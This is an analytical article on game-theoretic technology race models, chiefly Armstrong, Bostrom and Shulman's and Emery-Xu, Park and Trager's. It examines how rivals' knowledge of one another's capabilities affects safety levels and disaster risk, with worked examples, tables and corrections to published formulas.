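# Information about rivals' progress in technology race models

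## Race models and what rivals can know

A technology race model is a game-theoretic model in which rivals try to build the same technology first and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Economists and political scientists use these models to study the development of nuclear and biological weapons and, increasingly, of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Much of their work is about whether a race becomes safer or more dangerous when rivals learn more about each other.

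An AI developer might have a new model nearly ready and two months of safety tests still to run, which its managers could cut to two weeks. Running the full tests would pose little risk to its lead if the nearest rival is a year behind, but would probably lose it the lead if the rival is three weeks behind. The managers do not know how far behind the rival is, and they cannot tell whether it is cutting its own tests or has stopped work altogether.

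Something similar happened in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks so that staff could work on security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months usually separate one American developer from the next, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. The delay's effect on Anthropic's competitive position depends on those gaps, which Amodei can only estimate.

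### The basic game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the game that most later authors extend or argue with. Each competitor has a capability, which measures how good it is at building the technology before it gives up any safety. Each then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A competitor's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the one with the highest performance wins and builds the technology. The technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

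The game assigns each team a capability at random, with every value between 0 and an upper limit, µ, equally likely. A team can gain at most one point of performance by dropping every precaution, so a larger µ makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting. If µ is 10, that gain equals a tenth of the capability range, but if µ is 0.5, any team that drops all precautions beats any team that keeps them all, regardless of skill.

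The trade of safety for speed is an assumption, though developers describe something like it. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its model releases. That is the company's own account, and a later release is not quite the same as a lower chance of winning a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the trade-off differently. Its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so money spent on one is unavailable for the other. *AGI* means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board.

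### Enmity and decisiveness

A competitor's enmity, written e, measures how much worse it is for that competitor to lose to a rival who succeeds safely than to win. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, and a loser gets 1 − e when the winner's technology works. At e = 0, the competitor does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) trace enmity between competitors to two sources, existing rivalry and the size of the prize, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. As an example of the first, they presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The size of the prize matters because even bitter enemies have little reason to take large risks over a slightly better fighter jet, when they would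 lose little by coming second.

Armstrong and colleagues let the highest performance win every time. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their version, with two states whose performances are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins the race. Take a lead of 0.2. At m = 0 it is worth nothing and the race is a coin toss. At m = 1 the leader wins about 55 percent of the time, at m = 10 about 88 percent, and as m grows without limit the game turns back into the one with a certain winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues connect low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows what effort will buy. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would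 take, and a state could expect extra effort to pay.

### Equilibrium, and three cases of information

All these papers predict what competitors do by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not an agreement, and it can be bad for every competitor.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows both capabilities. If both keep full safety, the stronger team wins and the weaker one gets a payoff of 0.5. But the weaker team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8. The stronger team would then lower its own safety to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the stronger team's safety reached 0.4. The weaker team would then have no reason to cut further, because overtaking would require safety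 below 0.2, for an expected payoff below 0.2, while losing would give it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues give the general rule that the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time, though both teams would have preferred the stronger one to win at full safety.

This is the case of public information, in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Under private information, each competitor knows only its own capability and can't respond to its rivals', so it chooses a rule that sets a safety level for each capability it might have. The rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when each is the best reply to the others, averaged over the capabilities the rivals might have. With two competitors, the equilibrium safety level is one's own capability divided by 1 + e. Stronger competitors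 play safer because they are more likely to be ahead already.

In the no-information case, competitors do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defend this odd-sounding assumption by pointing to the AI research of their day, when teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. With n competitors in the same position, each wins with probability 1/n. If one lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. The change also adds a risk of disaster of ε/n, from the cases where the competitor would have won anyway. The expected gain equals this added risk at s = µ/(en), capped at full safety.

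The table applies the three rules to the same strong team, with µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, against a close rival and a distant one.

| Case | What a competitor knows | Winner's safety, 0.9 against 0.7 | Winner's safety, 0.9 against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | No capability, not even its own | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Private information | Its own capability | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Public information | Every capability | 0.4 | 1.0 |

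Revealing rivals' capabilities makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The overall effect of this information therefore depends on how often each kind of race occurs and how decisive races are.

In some later models, the race unfolds over time. Each competitor chooses a plan for how to respond to whatever it might see its rival do, and the same game can have several equilibria. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously choose their development speed while safety research advances at a steady pace. At intermediate levels of risk, racing forever and holding each other to the pace of safety research are both equilibria, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects of the other.

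### Four things a rival may know

"Information about a rival" covers at least four things, and a competitor can know one of them and be ignorant of the others.

Capability here means underlying strength, as in the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind slow-moving facts such as a state's GDP and military spending. In their game, as in that of Armstrong and colleagues, capability is the only thing anyone ever learns about a rival. Competitors can't see a rival's safety level, so they work it out by asking what a rival of that strength would choose.

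Position is how far a competitor has got, which may not match its underlying strength, since a strong developer may have started late and a weaker one may have gained ground by taking risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a simple case from Domingos and Han, in which a company moves 1.0 steps per round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it does not, and the game lasts nine rounds on average. After nine rounds, an always-unsafe company stands at 13.5 and an always-safe one at 9, even though they are equally strong. Fudenberg and Koh call this running total "capability". Position is also easy to misjudge from outside. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* listed three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. A rival going by public products would have placed Anthropic too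 far back.

Conduct is what a competitor is doing now, especially whether it is still developing or has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms learn only this about each other. The two firms advance at the same speed until one stops for good, and the other sees the stop either immediately or after a detection lag. During the lag, a rival that has stopped looks the same as one that has not. This question does not arise in the 2013 game, where everyone chooses once and has no later chance to observe the others.

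Safety practices are the precautions a competitor takes. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted both to their opponent's previous choice between safe and unsafe development and to their own place in the race. Outside the laboratory, a rival usually has only an announcement to go on. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that, along with its training delay, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using newly trained models in its own AI research. The delay concerns Anthropic's conduct and the waiting period concerns its safety practices, but competitors cannot confirm either.

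Much of the disagreement among these authors comes from studying different kinds of openness. Armstrong and colleagues study what happens when rivals learn each other's strength before a single, final choice, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when rivals can watch each other's progress, or see each other stop, and still have time to respond. A warning against the first kind of openness therefore doesn't apply to the second.

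### How the information travels

Rivals learn from several channels, each better suited to some facts than to others. Product releases are the most public. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026 alone, according to a Nikkei count in NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. A release shows what a developer could do when it finished the model, possibly months earlier. Publications reveal methods as well as results. American physicists reported their work on nuclear fission in open journals until around 1940, when, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, they began to conceal it. Public tests, such as the first hydrogen bomb explosions, reveal an achievement to everyone at once. Staff who change employers take knowledge with them, and leaks can expose plans that no product yet reveals. Spies may bring back the technology itself; Soviet espionage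 probably shortened the Soviet bomb programme by a year or two. Inspection requires the consent of the inspected party, and South Africa refused international inspectors while it built nuclear weapons in secret. Inspectors may also learn far more than they can pass on. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

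### The main positions

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, and they call the harm from knowing more an information hazard. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree for highly decisive races but find public knowledge safer than private knowledge when luck plays a larger part. In their two 2026 papers, Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can restrain themselves more easily when each soon sees what the other is doing, though they find cases where faster detection tempts a firm to wait for its rival to stop first. Another proposal is to let rivals see one another's precautions while capabilities stay private. All of these positions take competitors' knowledge as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, since real states choose what to reveal and spy on what others hide.

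## Why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk

Knowing a rival's capability makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer, so any general claim about openness depends on an average over many possible races. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that average by working out how safe the winner would be for every combination of capabilities the teams might have, then weighting each result by how likely the combination is. They conclude that risk rises with what the teams know. Their formulas support part of this conclusion, since a race in which nobody knows any capability is never more dangerous than one in which teams know something. But whether the race is safer when teams know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and on µ, the top of the capability range.

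### What the model assumes

Several smaller assumptions also affect the result. Each team's capability is drawn independently, so a team can't infer a rival's capability from its own. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and all teams know e, µ and the number of competitors even when they don't know any capabilities. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a reckless loser harms nobody, and a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it.

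Armstrong and colleagues also consider enmity only up to 1, which leaves out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The table gives the results for two teams, where x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard. Safety levels cannot exceed 1.

| Case | Equilibrium safety | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
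| No information | µ/(2e) | 1 − µ/(2e), or 0 once µ reaches 2e |
| Private information | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2µ/[3(1 + e)] up to µ = 1 + e, then (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| Public information | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(3e) up to µ = e, then e/µ − e²/(3µ²) |

### Why teams choose these safety levels

Under the no-information rule, a team weighs the slightly better chance of winning from cutting safety against the added risk in races it would have won anyway. When µ is large, a small cut in safety barely improves that chance, so both teams keep full precautions.

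Under private information, a team can at least base its safety level on its own capability. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the equilibrium rule gives a team with a capability of 1 a safety level of 0.5. The team has an even chance of being the stronger of the two, so the risk added by cutting safety by 0.01 lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Rivals follow the same rule and put half of any extra capability into safety, so the cut also lets the team overtake rivals up to 0.02 stronger. The chance of facing one is 0.02/2, or 1 percent, and beating it is worth 0.5. The expected gain is therefore also 0.005, so the team has no reason to change its safety level. A stronger team is more likely to win without the cut, so it has more to lose from added risk and chooses a higher safety level.

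Under public information, the laggard stops trying to overtake the leader once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, because losing is then worth as much to it as winning with even fewer precautions. The leader doesn't then raise its safety again because the laggard would win. In the equilibrium Emery-Xu and colleagues give, the laggard keeps a safety level of 1 − e times the leader's. In the earlier race of 0.9 against 0.7 with enmity 0.5, the leader settles at 0.4 and the laggard at 0.2, so both have a performance of 0.5 and the leader wins only by the narrowest margin. If the leader added any safety, the laggard would win at a safety level of 0.2, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

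### The narrow gap

Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, with enmity still at 0.5. If each knows only its own capability, both keep a safety level of about 0.6, and the winner runs a 40 percent risk of disaster. If each also learns the other's capability and nothing else changes, the leader's safety level falls to 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the race ends in disaster 98 percent of the time.

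Both sides do worse in equilibrium than they would with full safety. If both kept full safety, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5, but in equilibrium they get 0.02 and 0.01. The laggard has no way in the game to commit to staying behind, so if the leader kept full safety, the laggard could win by giving up slightly more than one percentage point of its own safety.

Once the capability gap Δ reaches the level of enmity e, the laggard would have to take so much risk to get ahead that it prefers to lose safely, and the leader can keep every precaution. With enmity at 0.5, a gap of 0.5 is enough. The gap needed is smaller when enmity is lower, because the laggard minds losing less.

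### Two worked examples

When two capabilities are random draws between 0 and µ, the higher one averages 2µ/3 and the gap between them averages µ/3.

In a race with µ = 2 and e = 1, each of the two teams sees its rival's victory as no better than a disaster. With no information, safety is 2/(2 × 1) = 1 and the risk is 0. With private information, the winner's capability averages 1.333 and its safety averages half of that, so the risk is 0.333. With public information, the winner's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The gap averages 0.667, so the risk would also be 0.333 without that maximum. But the gap is larger than 1 in a quarter of these races, and the excess adds no safety. This lowers average safety by one-twelfth and raises the risk to 0.417. Public knowledge does more harm than private knowledge here because the cap on safety keeps races with large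 gaps from making up for the close ones.

When µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, cutting corners matters far more than skill. With no information, safety is 0.5/(2 × 0.5) and the risk is 0.5. With private information, the winner's capability averages 0.333, which the team divides by 1.5 to reach an average safety of 0.222, so the risk is 0.778. With public information, the gap in capability averages 0.167, which gives an average safety of 0.333 and a risk of 0.667. No gap can exceed 0.5, so the leader never has a larger lead than full safety requires. In this race, teams that know only their own capability become safer by learning each other's.

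The same formulas give the average risk for other values. The middle row, with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, describes ordinary rivals who could gain as much from dropping all precautions as from having the best possible team.

| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.394 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.417 |
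| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.187 |

### Enmity and the spread of capabilities

Compared with private information, public information reduces risk most when enmity is low. With µ = 1 and e = 0.1, it cuts the risk from 39 percent to about 10 percent. Teams that know both capabilities rarely take large risks, since a capability gap of 0.1 is enough for full safety. At this level of enmity, a team that knows only its own capability uses ten-elevenths of it for safety, which leaves strong and weak teams with almost the same performance. If a strong team became slightly more careful, it would lose to a wide range of weaker rivals, all of them less careful than itself. It takes risks to keep them from winning, though it hardly minds losing in itself.

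When µ is large, private information is safer. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and it then wins only if its rival is weak too. A team that knows both capabilities takes risks whenever the rival is close, even if both are excellent. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, both teams are weak enough to take risks in 9 percent of races, while the gap is small enough for the leader to take risks in 19 percent. Doubling µ to 10 cuts the first figure to about 2 percent and the second only to about 10 percent. The difference grows with many teams, because all of them must be weak before a weak one can win.

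At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas make public information safer when µ is below 1.67 and private information safer when µ is above it. At the maximum enmity of 1, the paper describes private information as safer, but its formulas give a tie when µ is 1 or less and make private information safer only when µ is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate µ or e for real developers, so we can't tell where an actual race would fall in the table. They consider µ largely a feature of the technology, and enmity something people can work on, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculate the effect of one such measure, the windfall clause. Firms promise in advance to give part of any extremely large AI profits to good causes, so that the loser loses less. Suppose the winner gives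 away half, and firms regard a donation as 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Their formula then reduces an enmity of 1 to about 0.56. For µ = 2 with public information, that lowers the risk from 0.417 to about 0.25. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to drop the promise after learning each other's capabilities.

### The paper's claim and its results

According to the abstract, danger increases "the more teams know about each others' capabilities (and about their own)". This implies that risk rises steadily from no information through private to public information. In the first three rows of the table above, however, risk rises with private information and then partly falls with public information. In a section on "the curse of too much information", Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private when µ and enmity (e) are both low. They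 would encourage teams to share more in those races, and to keep what they know secret when either is higher.

The claim always holds when the comparison is with no information, but that comparison may matter least in practice. A team that hides its work from rivals still knows its own strength, so secrecy turns public information into private information and cannot produce the no-information case. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that case as a lower bound, since a real state is likely to have at least some understanding of how to build the technology. For a developer that can judge its own progress, the useful comparison is between private and public information, and the model does not settle which is riskier.

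Early readers nevertheless took the paper as an argument for secrecy. One commenter on the forum post announcing it, *A model of AI development*, was glad to have something to show people who complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was too secretive. The model supports secrecy only for certain values of µ and e.

Later authors have been more careful. Bova and colleagues write that knowledge "can" raise the risk, and Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the finding against public information only to races with high enmity. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sums up the model as showing that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives, and does not mention information.

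### More than two teams

Extra competitors make the race more dangerous in most cases, for reasons that depend on what teams know. With no information, each of n teams wins less often as n grows, so it has less to lose by taking risks. With public information, the leader still considers only the second-place team, but having more teams in the same range of capabilities shrinks the average gap between the top two to µ/(n + 1).

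With private information, by contrast, adding teams has two opposing effects. Each team divides its capability by 1 + e(n − 1), so at an enmity of 0.5 the divisor rises from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five, and every team that was already cutting corners cuts more. But only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. The second effect outweighs the first once µ is large enough. These are the average risks with enmity at 0.5.

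| Case | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Private information | 0.556 | 0.722 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| Public information | 0.417 | 0.672 | 0.097 | 0.219 |

At µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half if capabilities are private but more than doubles it if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge. They write that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and that somebody would have to make sure the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. In a recent static model that adds market structure, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that fragmentation raises the risk once a firm reaches AGI.

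### Caveats about the model

Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they did not attempt, such as giving teams a fuzzy idea of a rival's capability, letting them feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, and having the race unfold step by step instead of jumping to the equilibrium. They also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which makes it harder for teams to reach any agreement they need. The model leaves out this cost, which is serious because both teams would gain a great deal from an agreement in the dangerous cases. When Armstrong and colleagues published the model in *AI and Society* in 2016, they added the condition "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis" to the abstract.

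Miles Brundage doubted the trade-off between safety and speed at the centre of the game. In comments for *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for probing assumptions. Customers might reward careful firms, and AI that has to work closely with people might need to be safe to work well. Where safety does not slow development, a laggard cannot catch up by neglecting it, and knowing that a rival is close does no harm. A commenter under *A model of AI development* similarly complained that the model includes the savings from skimping on safety but leaves out the damage accidents do to a company's reputation.

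These objections imply a lower risk in all three cases, so they don't by themselves show which is safest. Developers do report some trade-off, but any estimate of how steep it is would be a guess.

### The cliff

The objection most relevant to information concerns the rule for winning. In the model, a team with a performance of 0.501 always beats one with 0.500. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, written largely with Nuño Sempere, calls this jump a "cliff". In its first example, two players with equal resources divide them between safety and capabilities, and whoever spends more on capabilities wins. A player who is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capabilities. This raises the chance of disaster only slightly, so it is always worth doing, and the other player then has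 the same incentive.

The post then replaces the cliff with a slope, so that spending more on capabilities raises the chance of winning gradually. A player should now move resources away from safety only if

(relative fall in the chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

Suppose two equally careful players each have a 50 percent chance of winning, an 80 percent chance that their technology is safe, and an enmity of 0.5, so each loses 0.5 if its rival wins. If cutting corners would raise a player's chance of winning to 51 percent and lower its chance of safety to 78.4 percent, both change by 2 percent of their starting values. The ratio of the safety drop to the gain in winning is 1, which is above 0.5, so the player should keep its precautions. If safety would drop only to 79.6 percent, the ratio is 0.25 and the player benefits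 from cutting corners. When cutting corners raises the chance of winning only gradually, a race to the bottom is no longer guaranteed, but players can still be tempted to take more risk.

Even facing a reckless rival, a player on the slope may prefer to stay careful. The post works through a simple case in which the player doesn't mind who wins as long as the technology is safe. In that case, the player should start moving resources out of safety only if its chance of winning is below one in four, according to a reader's correction to the algebra that the post's author accepted.

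The post notes that uncertainty about a rival's capability acts somewhat like a blurred chance of winning, and so smooths the cliff. In the private-information example above, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, whereas a laggard that knows it is 0.001 behind can go from losing to winning with the same cut. A commenter who had summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* found this a more satisfying explanation of the 2013 result than the one in the paper. The commenter concluded that giving real developers a little more information about each other is probably not a problem, because they are unsure who will win and a company can earn a lot without being first.

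The explanation is right about close races, but it is incomplete, because the cliff appears in every row of the tables above, including those where public information is safer than private. The commenter's point about companies that earn a lot without being first concerns low enmity, which the original model already includes. When enmity is low, that model favours openness over private knowledge unless µ is large. Uncertainty about who will win does change the model, and measuring the effect requires replacing the certain victory with odds of winning and solving the game again, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do.

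## Why openness can be safer when the outcome is uncertain

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which chance partly decides the winner. They favour public over private knowledge of capabilities unless the race is highly decisive. Part of their argument is sound, because chance does remove much of the danger when rivals know they are close. Their comparison with private information is weaker, because the rule they use for that case does not fit the game they describe.

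### How luck changes a close race

Under their rule, a state with a lead in performance has odds of winning of exp(m × lead) to 1, where m is decisiveness. It is as if a random amount were added to each state's performance after it chose its safety level, with smaller amounts for larger m. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, as m grows without limit, safety levels and payoffs approach those in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

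The race for the atomic bomb is an example of such luck. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work that Soviet scientists, who were behind, had already made the same discovery but failed to apply it.

When both states know both capabilities, each cuts safety until the gain from better odds of winning no longer exceeds the loss from the added risk. For example, two equal rivals with enmity 0.5 and m = 10 both settle at a safety level of 0.4. If one cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 percent, because at equal performance the chance rises by m/4 times the gain in performance. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the better odds add 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.005. The added risk in the races it would have won anyway takes away 0.01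 × 0.5 = 0.005, so neither state has a reason to change its safety level.

When the outcome is uncertain, two equal rivals choose a safety level of 2/(e × m), where e is enmity, or full safety if that is more than 1. This follows from the equilibrium conditions in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the article. With enmity 0.5 and m at 4 or below, they take every precaution, whereas they would take none if the winner were certain.

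The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster under these conditions for each of the three pairs of rivals from the earlier sections, with public information and enmity 0.5.

| Capabilities | Certain winner | m = 10 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 against 0.89 | 98% | 60% | under 1% |
| 0.9 against 0.7 | 60% | 51% | 3% |
| 0.9 against 0.3 | 0% | 4% | 3% |

Luck reduces the danger most for the closest pair, but it makes the lopsided race slightly more dangerous, because the laggard sometimes wins and takes fewer precautions than the leader. At m = 10, a laggard with a capability of 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.61 and wins 11 percent of the time, while the leader keeps full safety.

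In the forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues use this result to explain why leading AI laboratories publish their capabilities and still invest in safety research, a combination they say the 2013 model fails to predict. This is weak evidence for the role of luck, because low enmity would have the same effect in the 2013 model, and a research budget does not show how many precautions a laboratory takes when it is in a hurry.

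### The two effects of revealing capabilities

In this model too, revealing capabilities makes lopsided races safer and close ones more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues match these outcomes, and those under secrecy, to cases such as the space race and South Africa's nuclear programme.

Luck keeps safety from falling below a certain level in close races, and it only slightly reduces the benefit of openness in lopsided ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect openness to do more good than harm when decisiveness is low enough.

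To find where the balance tips, they simulate a race with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9. When m is close to 0, nobody takes any risk in any of the three information cases. As m rises, private information is at first the most dangerous case, and public information overtakes it at about m = 6. Emery and colleagues give the average safety on either side of that point. At m = 4, the risk of disaster is 36 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information. At m = 7, it is 45 percent and 47 percent. (The draft attaches these figures to an enmity of 0.2, but its own rules reproduce them at 0.9.)

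In this race, knowing the rival's capability makes no difference to the average risk when the winner is certain. For the same µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5 percent with either private or public information. Any gap between the two cases at lower m therefore comes from luck.

With no information, the race is much safer. According to the published formula, states in this simulation keep full safety until m reaches about 4.8, and the risk then rises towards 20 percent as m grows. Each state has an even chance of being the laggard and cannot tell whether cutting corners would help or harm it. Emery-Xu and colleagues present a proof that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. In the draft, they made the same claim about public information, but supported it only with plots for a few values of µ and enmity, and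 the published article no longer lists it as a formal result.

### Why risk falls so fast under public information

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the switch at m = 6 by how close the two states' performances are. Under public information with a certain winner, both states end up with almost the same performance. A small change in performance then has its largest effect on the chance of winning, at a rate of m/4. If m halves, the reward for cutting corners halves, and both states quickly become more careful. With enmity at 0.9, equal rivals keep a safety level of 0.11 at m = 20, 0.28 at m = 8 and 0.44 at m = 5, and reach full safety at about m = 2.2.

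Under private information, by contrast, the winner is usually some way ahead of the loser. A small cut in safety then changes the odds less to begin with, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to become careful more slowly as m falls. (The article labels the m/4 expression as the effect of a change in m, though it is the effect of a change in performance.)

In the draft, Emery and colleagues instead attribute the fall in risk to states that know they are far apart, and say that close rivals still take fairly large risks. The rule for equal rivals fits the published explanation better, since a close pair goes from no precautions to nearly half of full precautions by m = 5.

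### A problem with the private-information rule

The switch depends as much on the private-information curve as on the public one. For a state with capability x, the published rule sets safety at

∫ F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e

up to a maximum of 1, where the integral runs over all values of c up to x. F is the distribution of a rival's capability with luck already added.

Putting luck inside F treats it as part of a rival's capability, as if the rival knew its luck when it chose its safety level. More capable rivals put some of their extra capability into safety, so under this rule luckier rivals would too. A state that cut its safety slightly would then overtake more rivals than it does in the game as described, where luck is drawn after everyone has chosen. The rule therefore overstates both the reward for cutting safety and the resulting risk.

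The mismatch is easiest to see when µ shrinks towards zero. All states then have the same capability, so the three information cases become the same game. But with enmity 1 and m = 4, the rules for public information and for no information both give a safety level of 0.5, while the rule for private information gives 0.35.

Solving the private case numerically, with luck added after the choice, changes the simulated race considerably. The corrected figures below are approximate.

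| Decisiveness | Private, published rule | Private, luck after the choice | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 36% | about 24% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 45% | about 38% | 47% |
| Certain winner | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Private information is now safer at both m = 4 and m = 7, so the reversal at m = 6 disappears. From m = 4 to m = 7, risk falls almost as much under private information as under public information. With the published rule, risk under private information falls only about half as much.

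This result covers one race at two levels of decisiveness, and a general answer would require running the whole simulation again. Openness can still be safer with low µ and low enmity, where the certain-winner formulas favour public information, and a race with very high m comes close to those formulas. But the simulation no longer gives a reason to think that luck alone tips the balance from secrecy to openness. It still holds that, under public information, rivals who know they are close take far smaller risks when a small lead does not settle the race. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

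### The condition for a certain winner

A smaller error affects the other end of the scale. For races in which m is unlimited, the article says that public information is the riskier case as long as

µ > [(e + 1)³ + e²] / (3e)

Emery and colleagues print the same condition in the draft and attribute it to the 2013 model. But the formulas in that model lead to a square where this condition has a cube. When µ is at least 1 + e, they make public information riskier when

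µ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e)

At an enmity of 0.5, the printed condition gives a threshold of 2.42 instead of 1.67. The article's limit results agree with the squared version, since they reproduce the 2013 safety levels exactly.

The printed condition is correct but stricter than necessary. Public information is riskier for every µ above the printed threshold, and also for many values below it. The gap between the printed and actual thresholds is widest when enmity is high. Once enmity passes about 0.62, public information is riskier for every µ of 1 + e or more. At an enmity of 0.9, it becomes riskier when µ passes 1.44, while the printed condition sets the threshold at 2.84.

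### What makes a race decisive

The model can guide a decision about openness only if someone can judge how decisive a race is. In the draft, which is about firms and states competing to build transformative AI, decisiveness depends on how that technology will be developed. If developers can build it by training known algorithms with more computing power, the current gap between leader and laggard is likely to determine who wins. If they still need an algorithm that nobody has found, a laggard could find it first. Emery and colleagues conclude that hiding performance reduces risk in the first case and sharing it reduces risk in the second.

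The published article deals with states and military technologies, and takes most of its evidence from nuclear history. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it by how confident the participants sound. They assume that people who expect rapid progress, or feel sure of the key technical facts, also believe that extra effort will be worthwhile. This measures belief, which matters in the model because states act on the decisiveness they expect. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that hype can raise the risk, since a state that wrongly believes a technology is close may cut corners for an advantage that does not exist.

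Even with a good estimate of m, the draft's advice to share capabilities on the uncertain route depends on the faulty private-information rule. Its advice to hide capabilities on the predictable route is better supported, at least where µ or enmity is high, because it agrees with the 2013 formulas.

### When the loser's safety also counts

In the basic game, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But the losing state may run dangerous tests during the race, or build a weaker version of the technology afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety level and 1 − γ on the loser's, where γ is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 only the winner's safety matters, as in the basic game, and at γ = 0.5 both matter equally.

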